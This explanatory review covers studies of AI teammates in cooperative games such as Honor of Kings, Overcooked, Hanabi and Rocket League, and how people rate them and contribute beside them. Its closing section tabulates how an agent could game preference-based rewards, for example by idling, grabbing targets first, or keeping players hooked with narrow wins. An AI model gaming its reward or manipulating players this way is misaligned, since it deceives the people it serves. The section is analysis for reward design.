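Gao and colleagues say they calculated the intervals over games, but three of Wukong's are too wide for that. Even if half of the 150 ratings were 1 and half were 5, which is the greatest possible disagreement, the interval would be about ±0.32. The researchers probably averaged each player's ratings first, then calculated the interval from the 15 averages. If so, the result is more trustworthy, because one person's ratings tend to be similar and treating them as 150 separate opinions would have exaggerated the certainty.

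For gaming experience and overall preference, a score of 3 meant close to playing with human teammates. The top 1% group rated Wukong almost exactly 3, while the top 30% group rated it well below that. Both groups rated RLHG around 4, or "good". That is encouraging, but participants were comparing the agents with their memories of human teammates. A proper comparison would have included some matches with human teammates.

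On the question about help with their own goals, 3 meant that the agent neither helped nor hindered. The top 30% group gave Wukong 2.10, close to the rating for a slight hindrance, and RLHG 3.50, halfway between no effect and slight help. By their ratings, most of the improvement came from the agent no longer hindering them. The top 1% group, by contrast, thought Wukong made almost no difference to their goals and RLHG helped slightly.

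The instructions may have widened these gaps by leading players to expect help with their individual goals, which Wukong had never learned to provide. Players whose instructions mentioned only winning might have judged it less harshly. But everyone read the same instructions whichever agent they had, so the wording can't explain the gaps unless the agents also behaved differently.

Hiding the agents' identities has a similar limit. It prevents participants from favouring an agent because they know it is the new one, but after a few matches they could probably tell which teammates stayed close and which didn't. Some of the voluntary comments suggest that the contrast was obvious. One participant wrote that the Wukong agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued", and another wrote that the RLHG agents had provided the resources they needed.

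Participants preferred RLHG even though they were instructed to win and offered a bonus for winning. The bonus was a weak test of that preference, because the observed drop in win rate cost a participant only about nine cents a match. Gao and colleagues conclude that the better experience outweighed the lost matches, a fair conclusion for these 30 people and a drop of around five percentage points. They didn't report separate ratings for wins and losses, which would have helped predict how people would react to a larger drop.

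The trial also had only 30 players, whereas Siu and colleagues collected ratings from 241 people in their study of Hanabi. Each of those people played four games with one agent and four with another, then compared the two. The *Honor of Kings* players each played more, which makes each player's average more reliable, but the trial reflects fewer people's preferences. The same 30 people had also chosen the goals that RLHG trained on, so the agent suited their priorities unusually well. Players who cared less about their MVP score might like it less.

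### Following the player and leaving the monster

Gao and colleagues describe two situations in which the agents behaved differently. In one, the participant went to the top lane. The Wukong agent ignored them and they achieved nothing, while the RLHG agent followed and helped them get a highlight. In the other, the participant wanted a monster. The Wukong agent competed for it and took it, while the RLHG agent let the participant take it.

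An agent that helps by accompanying a player can't defend a turret or gather gold elsewhere at the same time, so its team may be more likely to lose. An agent that helps by leaving a monster to a player gives up little, since the team still gets the monster and the agent can do something else. Leaving the monster also means the player has more to do.

If most of RLHG's help were of the second kind, a much simpler agent might provide it, such as Wukong with an added rule against competing with the human for monsters. That might especially please the top 30% group, whose main complaint seems to have been that Wukong hindered them. But the rule wouldn't help a player who needed support in a fight, and highlights, which depend on fights, roughly doubled in the top 30% group.

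The two situations can't show how much each kind of help contributed, because the researchers chose them as examples of RLHG benefiting the player. In the simulated matches, they measured how often each agent followed the human model. Taking the same measurement in the matches with people would show whether following increased there too, and comparing it with the results of individual matches might show whether following caused the team to win less often.

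### What the trial can't separate

Besides its reward for the human's goals, RLHG had the human baseline, the gain network, the partner embedding and extra training with a human model, all of which Wukong lacked. Any of these could have contributed to the higher ratings.

The trial left out HRE, the natural comparison for testing the human baseline. This spared participants many defeats, but it means the trial gives much stronger evidence for rewarding an agent for the human's goals than for RLHG's particular way of doing so.

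A second useful comparison would be an agent that had the same extra training with the human model but no human reward. Some of what participants liked may have come just from the agents' training with a teammate unlike themselves. If this agent had also scored around 4 for gaming experience, the human reward would matter less than it seems to.

A more recent study of a different kind of agent does include such a comparison. In *CollabBench*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to cooperate with simulated players of varied personalities in Overcooked and in household tasks. The models received one reward for completing the task efficiently and another for how supportive they were at each step. When the researchers removed the reward for supportiveness, the models communicated less and began to play as though alone. In a user study, people found models trained with that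 reward more helpful, trustworthy and empathetic.

This supports the idea that a teammate needs a reward for more than the task, but it doesn't replicate the RLHG trial. Qian and colleagues rewarded a supportive manner, while RLHG rewarded kills, assists and other progress by the player. A teammate could have a supportive manner without helping the player progress, or the reverse. Their training also made the model 19.5% more efficient, so they found no sign of the trade-off seen in *Honor of Kings*. This is probably because they started with a small general-purpose model that had plenty to learn about the tasks. Wukong was already an expert at winning, so almost any change to its priorities was likely to make it win less.

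The trial also does not show whether anyone became a better player. Participants switched between the two agents at random, so any change in their play over the 20 matches would be hard to credit to either one, and nobody played without the agents afterwards. RLHG could plausibly have helped or harmed their skills. Fighting more monsters gives a player practice, but a player who always has an escort has less reason to learn when a fight is too dangerous to start. To find out, the researchers could have given each participant only one type of agent and had everyone play with human teammates before and after.

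## How much people contribute beside trained agents

*Honor of Kings* tracks each player's kills, deaths and resources, so Gao and colleagues could see what their participants achieved even in lost matches. Overcooked has only a team score, which doesn't show whether the human passed the agent every onion or spent the round putting onions on a counter while the agent ignored them and fetched its own.

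*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the one that introduced NestRL, proposes counting how often one teammate uses what the other has provided. It compares two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the cooks walk around a central counter and either can make soup alone, though passing onions across the counter saves a long walk. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, and neither can make soup without the other.

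### Counting useful exchanges

The method first translates a recorded game into STRIPS, a notation that researchers developed in 1971 for planning programs. STRIPS describes each action by the facts that must be true before it (its preconditions), the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Here is a human passing an onion to an agent:

| Step | Cook | Action | Must be true before | Becomes true |
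|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Takes an onion from the dispenser | Human's hands are empty | Human holds the onion |
| 2 | Human | Puts it on the counter | Human holds the onion, counter is empty | Onion is on the counter |
| 3 | Agent | Picks it up | Onion is on the counter, agent's hands are empty | Agent holds the onion |
| 4 | Agent | Puts it in the pot | Agent holds the onion, pot has room | Onion is in the pot |

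Step 2 makes true something that step 3 needs, and different cooks perform the two steps. Biswas and colleagues call such a pair of actions an *interdependence*:

$$\text{add}(a_j^{t_0}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k}), \qquad i \neq j$$

Here *j* is the giver, *i* is the receiver, and the receiver acts *k* steps after the giver. Steps 1 and 2 are linked in the same way, but they don't count because the human performs both.

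An interdependence is *constructive* if it meets two further conditions. The object must become part of the goal, so the onion must go into a soup that the team serves. The exchange also can't be part of a loop, so the giver can't get the onion back in the same state, and the receiver can't have held it in that state before. Otherwise, two cooks could raise their count by passing one onion back and forth.

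The formula is stricter than the program that does the counting. Read literally, it requires the receiver to need everything that the giver's action makes true. But putting down an onion, for example, also leaves the human's hands empty, which is of no use to the agent. The program only requires the receiver to need at least one of the action's effects, which makes more sense.

The first condition has a similar problem. In the coin example, the agent that pulls the obstacle away clears a path that the human needs, so the pull should count as help. But the formal definition would exclude the pull because the obstacle isn't part of the goal. Biswas and colleagues use a looser test when they describe how the measure would work in a rescue game. The goal of that game is to treat victims, but a firefighter who puts out a fire so that a nurse can treat a victim faster has still made a constructive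 contribution. By this test, pulling the obstacle counts as one contribution and pushing it counts as none, even though the team gets the coin either way.

A team with few interdependences hasn't necessarily worked badly, because some kinds of help don't involve an exchange. Two cooks who each fill a different pot may be dividing the work sensibly, but they create no interdependences. A cook who steps out of the way also creates none, and neither does an *Honor of Kings* agent that leaves a monster for the player.

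### Four agents in two kitchens

The researchers tested Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), MEP, HSP and a similar method called COLE, all of which train an agent to maximise the team's score with a varied population of partners. In the first test, a scripted partner in the optional kitchen kept putting onions on the counter. The agent only had to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup.

Over 50 runs, COLE scored 36 points on average and MEP scored 43. But COLE's team averaged only 0.60 constructive interdependences, compared with 4.43 if both cooks had followed the plan, and MEP's averaged 0.83, compared with 6.59. COLE failed to take up 89% of the exchanges that the partner started, and MEP 76%. HSP and FCP took up none and scored zero. The zero scores are surprising because an agent can cook alone in this kitchen, but perhaps the scripted partner got in their way.

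A team can score more while exchanging less. When two copies of the same agent played together in the optional kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE averaged 10.2 constructive interdependences and HSP averaged 1.8. When paired with a model of human players, HSP scored 160 with 4.5 constructive interdependences, while COLE scored 100 with 7.5.

Biswas and colleagues also recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot. Most had never played Overcooked. The participants played 16 one-minute rounds, each with a different trained agent. The table gives the averages per round. The number per soup assumes that each soup earned the usual 20 points.

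| Cooperation | Agent | Score | Constructive interdependences | Per soup | Human-initiated exchanges left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Optional | MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 82% |
| Optional | HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 0.7 | 81% |
| Optional | FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 98% |
| Required | COLE | 56.9 | 11.37 | 4.0 | 38% |
| Required | MEP | 44.1 | 8.69 | 3.9 | 40% |
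| Required | HSP | 60.6 | 12.05 | 4.0 | 41% |
| Required | FCP | 35.3 | 7.06 | 4.0 | 37% |

In kitchens that required cooperation, the correlation between score and constructive interdependences was 0.81. Biswas and colleagues take this to mean that score is a reliable guide to cooperation in such kitchens, which is true mostly because of the layout. Three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, so every team had about four constructive interdependences per soup, whichever agent was playing, and counting them is nearly the same as counting soups.

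In the optional kitchen, the correlation between score and constructive interdependences was only 0.19, so differences in score account for about 4% of the variation in constructive interdependences. COLE's teams scored more than three times as much as FCP's but had fewer constructive interdependences per soup. A researcher could learn very little from the scores alone about whether the cooks were working together.

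The program counts putting an onion on the counter as the start of an exchange because the other cook could pick it up. But people also put things down to free their hands, so some of the unanswered exchanges may never have been offers. This mistake is less common in the required kitchen, where people have hardly any reason to put an onion on the dividing counter except to pass it, so it may explain some of the gap between 37–41% and 70–98%. It can't explain all of the agents' failures, though, because the scripted partner put its onions down for the agent to use, and the agents still ignored at least three-quarters of them.

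FCP's results also show that the number of constructive interdependences doesn't indicate who adapted to whom. FCP left 98% of people's exchanges unanswered, yet its teams averaged about one constructive interdependence per round. In most of these, the human must have adapted to the agent by using something it had put down.

With COLE in the optional kitchen, teams averaged 6.3 exchanges per round that failed the conditions and 1.9 that met them. Some of the exchanges that failed may have been ordinary teamwork that ran out of time, since an onion still in the pot when the minute ends hasn't been served in a soup.

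Participants' impressions were more favourable. In the optional kitchen, they rated the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together 3.33 out of 5 on average, where 3 was neutral. Biswas and colleagues see this as a reason not to rely on impressions alone. That is fair, but the participants may also have noticed help that the measure does not count, such as an agent moving aside or filling the other pot.

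### Rewarding cooperation in training

Passing onions is the faster plan in the optional kitchen, but agents trained to score points don't learn it because it works only if both cooks take part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pair serves four soups if both follow the passing plan, three if each works alone, and one if only one of them tries to cooperate. If an agent's partner joins in 20% of the time, the agent can expect 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 soups from trying the plan and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 from working alone. Trying the plan is better only if the partner joins in more than 40% of the time. Early in training, partners rarely do, so the agent stops trying and never gets good at the better plan. Researchers call this the shadowed equilibrium problem.

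One remedy is to reward the exchanges themselves. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues changed the training reward to

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{teaming}}$$

where *r*_teaming measures constructive interdependences and α is 0.3. They trained FCP, MEP and HSP for 5 million steps with this reward and again with the task reward alone. With the new reward, constructive interdependences rose steadily during training. With the task reward alone they hardly changed. The task score was about the same in both cases.

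The experiment shows that agents can learn to exchange more without scoring less, at least with their training partners. The researchers didn't test the new agents with people. The unchanged score is also a little worrying, because if the extra exchanges had saved the cooks time, the teams should have served more soup. The agents may have learned to put onions on the counter when they could have taken them straight to the pot. The rule against loops doesn't prevent this, because each onion changes hands only once.

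This reward also doesn't depend on who does what. An agent could earn it by leaving all the fetching to the human or by doing it all itself. RLHG's human reward, by contrast, depends only on what the human achieves. A developer who wanted the human to do a particular share of the cooking would have to add that to the reward.

### The same score with different roles

A team's score can also stay level while its members' roles change. In the Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, each participant played 20 rounds in a cramped kitchen with the same self-play agent. Team scores stayed level over those rounds, while people delivered a growing share of the dishes. The analysis included 23 of the 29 people recruited online and excluded those who were inactive or left the page.

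People can deliver a growing share of the soups without doing a growing share of the work, because delivery is only the last step in making a soup and the agent may have put in all three onions. The researchers think that people preferred serving to filling the pot. The bonus of 3 cents per dish delivered may have encouraged this, since anyone who thought only their own deliveries counted had a reason to take over the serving. Counting every onion, dish and soup handled by each cook would measure each cook's contribution better.

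The study also had 18 pairs of people, whose scores rose steadily over the same number of rounds. The researchers suggest that people who played with the agent were probably improving too, without it showing in the score. The human pairs can't confirm this, because they were recruited separately and some of their improvement probably came from getting used to each other. The researchers ran the study to demonstrate their software and describe it as a proof of concept.

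### Replacing a teammate in Super Mario Party

A skilled agent can also make the people around it contribute less. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski tested this in *Super Mario Meets AI* (2025) with a minigame from Nintendo's Super Mario Party in which players have one minute to collect ingredients for recipes. Kogut describes the experiment in a Harvard Business Review interview, *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024).

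The study had 110 teams of two. Each person first played four rounds alone, which let the researchers measure their skill. Two teams then played side by side on one screen, where they could bump into each other. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI player replaced one member of some teams, and everyone played six more. In *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019) had planned to give a third of the teams an AI player and a third a new human player, and to leave the rest unchanged.

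Playing alone, the AI player collected 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of the participants beat it. If players' solo results added up, replacing a person with the AI would raise a team's total from 12.8 to 13.9. But in the first round after the change, teams with an AI player collected 8% less than teams that had kept their original members.

By a rough calculation, the remaining human might have collected a third fewer ingredients than they would alone. If a team would normally collect 12.8 ingredients, a drop of 8% leaves 11.8. If the AI still collected 7.5 of them, the human collected 4.3. The true loss could be smaller, because the AI may have been slowed down too. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people became less productive beside the AI. They were worse at anticipating its movements and bumped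 into other players more often.

The shortfall halved over the next four rounds and was gone by the last round. It averaged about 4% over all six, or roughly three ingredients in total.

Kogut attributes the drop to lower sociability, which he says reduced people's motivation, effort and trust. The collisions suggest a simpler explanation, that people needed a few minutes to learn how the AI moved. This fits the teams' quick recovery better than distrust does, because people were even more suspicious of AI after playing with it, according to Columbia Business School. Low motivation could still have contributed to the first bad round.

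The effect also depended on skill. Weaker teams lost the most, while the most skilled teams collected slightly more with an AI player than before. In the RLHG trial, weaker players benefited about as much as stronger ones. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because every RLHG participant was an experienced player and its agents had been trained to help. Nintendo's AI player came with the game, and the researchers didn't train it to work with people.

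Teams that hadn't changed also did worse when the team beside them got an AI player. In the first round, their decline made up about half of the two teams' combined drop. Kogut says a new human player didn't disrupt the neighbouring team this way. He doesn't say how much a team's own performance dropped when it got a new human member, so it is hard to tell how much of the 8% came from the AI and how much from losing a familiar partner.

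This kind of loss doesn't seem to require a mismatch in skill. In University of Newcastle's *The best team player* (2023), researchers matched an AI's skill to that of human players in a game like Pong. Pairs of people still did better than a person with an AI, and they were better at understanding and adjusting to their partner.

### What happens when the agent leaves

None of these experiments tested whether people played better afterwards without the agent. Participants in the constructive interdependence study played with a new agent every round, while those in the CoGrid study kept the same one for all 20 rounds. In Super Mario Party, the AI player stayed until the end.

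The Super Mario Party experiment came closest to measuring whether playing with the AI affects how much people improve. The researchers had already measured how well each person played alone in four one-minute rounds. Repeating those rounds at the end would have shown whether people who had played with the AI improved more or less than the others.

A test in Overcooked would need to be longer. Someone who practises with an agent may learn to cook faster, which is useful with any partner, or may only learn which way that agent walks around the kitchen. To find out which, researchers could have people play alone and with a human stranger, both before and after practising. Some would practise with the agent, some with another person and some alone. Researchers would need the group that practises alone because almost anyone gets better at a new game after 20 rounds.

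Practising with an agent may have mixed results. A person who leaves the onions to the agent gets plenty of practice at serving but little at filling pots. A person who practises with an agent that takes every onion they offer may learn to cooperate well, then do badly with a partner who ignores the counter. In the puzzle studies of AI assistance, people who did well with help didn't always do better later.

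Any lasting benefit also depends on people continuing to play. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) describes a problem for game designers, who soon bore players with an easy game but drive beginners away with strong competition. *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, in which dozens of players fight to be the last alive, had this problem as its players became more experienced. In 2020, its developers began adding AI opponents to some matches. These were slightly worse than the average human player, and the game did not identify them as AI.

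After the change, players spent about 50% more time in the game and played in teams about 28% more, according to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*. The journal article, *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, reports that both effects were stronger for novices. It uses mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing how one thing might lead to another, and concludes that players probably took their extra successes as a sign of their own ability, which made them more confident and more willing to play with friends.

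The study is evidence about confidence and continued play. It doesn't show that anyone became more skilled, since players win more often when some of their opponents are weaker. A helpful teammate might not have the same effect on confidence. The *Battlegrounds* players couldn't tell when they had beaten an AI, so they could take credit for every win, but a player whose agent follows them into each fight can see that they had help.

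## Which AI teammates players prefer

Participants in the *Honor of Kings* trial rated the human-gain agents well above Wukong, but they differed from it in so many ways that it's unclear from the ratings which behaviour people liked. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) built five simple agents that differ by only a rule or two and had people choose between them.

### Five ways to share the targets

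In the game, a human and an agent try to earn a high team score by each moving a square around a circular arena to collect moving targets worth up to 15 points. Clicking on a target sends the player's square to meet it, so the skill is in choosing targets rather than steering. A target disappears when either player reaches it, and a marker shows which target each player is chasing.

All five agents use the same planner, which compares every sequence of up to three targets and picks the most valuable. It switches to a new plan only if that plan is at least 20% better, because people in pilot tests found agents too erratic when they switched more readily.

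- The *Ignorant* agent plans without knowing what the human is chasing.
- The *Omit* agent leaves alone the target the human has clicked on, and any others the human will hit on the way.
- The *Divide* agent also keeps to the half of the arena that the human isn't in.
- The *Delay* agent follows the Omit rule but pauses before choosing each new target, for about as long as the human has recently been taking to choose.
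- The *Bottom-Feeder* agent follows the Omit rule but goes for the least valuable targets.

The analysis covered 287 people. Each played a three-minute round with each of two agents, rated both and chose the one they preferred. They then repeated this with a different number of targets and the same two agents, which had new names and colours so that people would judge them afresh.

| Agent | Chosen, with up to 5 targets at once | Chosen, with up to 15 |
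|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |

The Ignorant agent scored the most of any agent, and its human partners scored the least. With few targets, its teams had the highest total, closely followed by Omit's. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, though the difference was too small to mean much. Leaving the human's targets alone therefore reduced the team's score little or not at all, because people collected most of what the agent gave up.

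Each percentage in the table is based on about 115 choices, so the margin of error is roughly 9 points. The Bottom-Feeder and Omit agents were effectively tied when there were few targets, but chance can't explain the Ignorant agent's unpopularity.

Training an agent to raise the human's score may not produce a teammate people prefer, as the results for the Bottom-Feeder suggest. With many targets, people scored the most when playing with it, yet they chose it only 44% of the time. In direct comparisons with Omit, they chose it 56% of the time with few targets but only 16% with many. An agent that picks up the leftovers is useful when targets are scarce, but when they are plentiful, it goes after nearly worthless targets while good ones escape. People can see this, and they rated it less competent than even the Ignorant agent.

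The simple alternative to the human-gain agent was to stop Wukong competing with the human for monsters. Omit follows a similar rule, so these results make that alternative more attractive. But players showed the Omit agent exactly what they wanted by clicking on it, while an agent in *Honor of Kings* would have to guess from the way a player moves. Mayer and colleagues also programmed their agents by hand, partly because trained ones would have been too demanding to run in participants' browsers, so the experiment doesn't show how to train an agent to behave the way people like.

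### Steals and unequal scores

To find out what drove the choices, Mayer and colleagues fitted a model of the odds that someone would choose agent *X* over agent *Y*:

$$\log\frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - y_i)$$

Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the same measurement taken with each agent, βᵢ is its weight, and β₀ accounts for a preference for whichever agent came first. One measurement was the number of *steals*, in which the agent took a target the human had marked first. Another was inequality, the absolute difference between the human's score and the agent's.

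The Bayes factors in brackets show how strongly the data support including each measurement. A value above 10 is strong evidence for an effect, and a value near 1 provides almost no evidence for or against one.

| Measurement | Weight, up to 5 targets | Weight, up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Steals | −0.745 (8,102) | −0.201 (2.5) |
| Inequality | −0.300 (7.1) | −0.468 (272) |
| Human's score | +0.258 (1.2) | +0.131 (1.3) |
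| Agent's score | +0.325 (1.4) | +0.058 (0.8) |

When there were few targets, one extra unit of steals on the model's scale multiplied an agent's odds of being chosen by e^−0.745, or about 0.47. An agent with a 50% chance would drop to about 32%. Steals mattered less when there were many targets, presumably because the human could easily find another.

Mayer and colleagues' results suggest that people cared how they did relative to the agent, and minded falling behind it more than getting ahead. The paper concludes that people's preferences didn't depend on their own score or the agent's, but the data don't quite support that. Bayes factors close to 1 are inconclusive, and by the paper's own scale, evidence of no effect would need a value below one third. Inequality also depends on both scores. If the agent has 60 points and the human 40, five more points for the human reduce the gap from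 20 to 15, so a penalty for inequality already gives some credit for the human's score.

The measurements of play predicted only 62% of choices correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. People's ratings predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many. That is less impressive than it sounds, because people gave the ratings just before choosing and may have rated everything about their favourite more highly. Feeling like a team was a strong predictor with few targets, and fun was the strongest with many. Perceived competence predicted little in either case.

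### Diversity and blunders in Hanabi

Siu and colleagues looked for measures of an agent's play that would predict people's opinions before anyone played with it. The participants in their Hanabi study played with eight agents between them, including one that moved at random, and rated each on six statements about matters such as trust and predictability. The table gives the correlations between several measures and the total rating:

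| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final score with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Diversity of actions | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| Link between one player's move and the next player's | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |

All of these measures except the final score come from games between agents. Diversity is the entropy of the agent's moves. It is zero for an agent that always discards and highest for one that uses all 20 possible moves equally often. The link between moves is their mutual information, which empowerment also uses.

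With the random agent excluded, the final score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, diversity for 9% and the link between moves for 11%. None of the three is a strong predictor, and score is the weakest.

The evidence that players prefer agents with diverse play is especially weak. The random agent had the most diverse play and the lowest rating, so including it eliminates the correlation between diversity and rating. Without it, only seven agents remain, and the three most diverse were all trained with off-belief learning, a method that discourages private conventions. These three were among the best liked, but players may have liked them because their hints were understandable rather than because their play was diverse.

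The evidence about blunders is more direct, because participants could press a button whenever a move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, that card was already known to be unplayable. Agents seldom made such moves, so people clearly noticed them. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often lowers the rating by 9 points on a 35-point scale. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

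A good move can also look like a blunder. Siu and colleagues mention AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which commentators first took for a mistake. This does no harm when the agent is an opponent, but a human teammate who loses trust after such a move may stop acting on the agent's hints. Siu and colleagues therefore suggest either training the agent to avoid these moves or explaining them in advance.

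Players may still care about the score. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three trained agents, and 48 of them ranked the highest-scoring one first. It averaged 476 points, against 370 and 356 for the others. People could easily notice a lead that large, whereas the Ignorant and Omit agents' teams scored about the same, so people had to judge those agents on other grounds. The highest-scoring agent had also learned to predict its partner's intentions, so people may have liked it for being considerate as well as for its score.

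### Believing that a teammate is an AI

People's opinions of a teammate might also depend on what they think it is. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) tested this with a virtual spacecraft that needs three pilots. One steers left and right, one steers up and down, and one controls the speed. The team has to fly through a series of rings that get smaller.

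Ten teams consisted of three people new to the task. In twelve others, two newcomers flew with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was really an expert experimenter with a disguised voice, who always controlled the speed. Even with an expert, these teams got through significantly fewer rings than the teams of three newcomers (p = 0.0001). The difference was clear on the medium and small rings but not on the large ones.

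Alice pressed the controls about as often as the human speed pilots did, but her teammates pressed theirs much more often, and talked less, than people in all-human teams. Qin and colleagues think the teammates were compensating for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings. They came to trust Alice more with each of the three sessions, and by the last they rated her about as helpful as a human in the same role, though the gap in performance remained.

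The teams with Alice may have done worse for reasons other than the label "AI". She used a monitor and keyboard while the other pilots wore headsets, and her voice was artificial. She also already knew the task, while the all-human teams learned it together. She may have set a speed that her two beginner teammates found hard to handle, which would explain the extra button presses even if they did not distrust her. A cleaner experiment would put the same expert, with the same voice and equipment, in every team and change only how the expert is introduced.

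Other work doesn't point to a general penalty for being an AI teammate. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found no detectable change in cooperation when a group member was labelled as AI in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. Players saw only the group's combined contributions, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had done. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) suggests that recognising an AI could even help, because people would stop spending effort on courtesies that only a human partner needs. In the *Honor of Kings* trial, both sets of teammates were agents, so a general dislike of AI can't explain why people preferred one set to the other.

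### Sharing one set of controls

Without an AI teammate, some players would not play at all. Mascetti, Manzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments*, studied 13 people who find standard controllers difficult. They played Rocket League, football played with cars, and each decided which of six controls to keep and which to hand to a copilot. Eleven kept at least some of the steering. Each played one match of about five minutes with a human copilot and one with a software copilot.

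Seven participants said they couldn't have played without a copilot. Seven preferred the human copilot and five the software, but with so few people the difference is too small to show which one players prefer. The human copilot was also the study's supervisor, so some participants may have said they preferred the human out of politeness. Those who preferred the human liked being able to talk, agree on tactics and ask for a jump or a boost. Those who preferred the software liked not having to ask another person for help, and two found that it played better and more predictably.

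Ten of the 13 participants said they would keep using the software at home, including five who had preferred the human partner. Those five may have wanted an agent that is available at any hour.

The software's developers had trained it to win matches on its own. Mascetti and colleagues adapted it to operate only the controls a participant had given up, but it kept its expert tactics and reacted in about 67 milliseconds. In one match, a participant kept control of the boost and handed over the steering. As the boost fuel ran down, the software turned the car away from the ball to collect more. This was sensible, but the participant couldn't tell why the car had turned. Another participant sometimes stopped playing for a while when the car did something unexpected.

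Some participants also lost track of who had done what. One took credit for a good jump that the copilot had made, and another blamed themselves when the copilot missed the ball. Participants suggested on-screen arrows to show what the copilot was about to do, and voice commands to direct it.

### Pleasing players and helping them

Players' preference for an agent is poor evidence that it helps them. The player who took credit for the software's jump was presumably pleased but had learned nothing about jumping. Alice's teammates came to trust her, but their teams didn't catch up. With few targets, people liked the Bottom-Feeder about as much as Omit, although Omit's teams scored more. An agent that made players practise their weak points might be useful but unpopular.

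An agent can help people only while they are willing to play with it. Suppose one agent improves a player's results by 20% but only 30% of players keep it, while another improves them by 10% and 80% keep it. Averaged over everyone who tries each agent, the first improves results by 6% and the second by 8%. Players' willingness matters especially in games, which people play by choice. McKee and colleagues let participants choose whether to play the next round with the agent or alone, and participants' impressions of the agent explained their choices better than their scores did.

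Most preference studies leave out the option of playing alone. Mayer and colleagues' participants had to pick one of two agents, so Omit's 65% share doesn't mean that 65% of people wanted it as a teammate. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which participants will say whether they would rather play alone or with an agent.

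An agent can only help people who are willing to play with it, but their willingness doesn't show how much it helps. A developer could first find out which agents people would keep, then use a separate test to choose the most helpful of those, such as how well people play afterwards without the agent. The two aims often won't conflict. For example, replacing the Ignorant agent with Omit pleased people and raised their scores, with almost no loss to the team.

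### Turning preferences into rewards

Siu and colleagues hope that measures like theirs will eventually shape training rewards, and they recommend combining several with the task score. Some researchers already build social preferences into agents. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, do so with altruism and fairness in games where each player's interests conflict with the group's. But an agent will find the easiest way to earn any reward, which may not be what people liked:

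| What people seem to like | Possible reward | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the targets they are chasing | Penalty for taking a target the human marked first | Mark every good target before the human can |
| Contributing about equally | Penalty for the gap between scores | Stop scoring when the scores are level |
| Varied play | Bonus for diverse actions | Move at random |
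| No obvious blunders | Penalty for playing a card known to be unplayable | Lose before many cards are known |
| Having fun | Score from a model trained on players' ratings | Arrange easy successes that feel earned |
| Wanting to play again | Reward for every further match | Keep players hooked with narrow wins |

Two of these have already happened without training towards them. The random Hanabi agent had the most diverse actions. It also had one of the lowest rates of playing cards known to be unplayable, probably because its games ended so early.

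The right weight can keep the agent from gaming the reward by idling. Suppose the reward is the team's score minus λ times the gap between the players, and the agent is ahead by 60 points to 40. If the agent scores one more point, the team's score and the gap both grow by 1, so the reward changes by 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, the agent does better by standing still. If the human takes that point instead of the agent, the team's score is the same but the gap is 2 smaller, so the reward is 2λ higher. A weight between 0 and 1 therefore gives the agent no reason to idle, and encourages it to leave points for the human if the human will collect them.

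A penalty for steals is harder to fix because it depends on who marks a target first. A designer could have the agent predict which targets the human is likely to want and penalise the agent for taking them, but this would require a good model of the human.

Ratings avoid having to choose a formula, but an agent can score well in many ways if players are only asked how much they like it. More specific questions would make this harder. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires developed in three studies with 409 people. One covers the partner's behaviour, including whether the partner is reliable and makes its intentions clear. The other covers the sense of being a team, including what the person contributed. An agent that did all the work pleasantly should score well on the first but badly on the questions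 about the person's contribution. The player who took credit for the software's jump would still have answered those questions wrongly, so a developer would need to check the ratings against a record of who did what.
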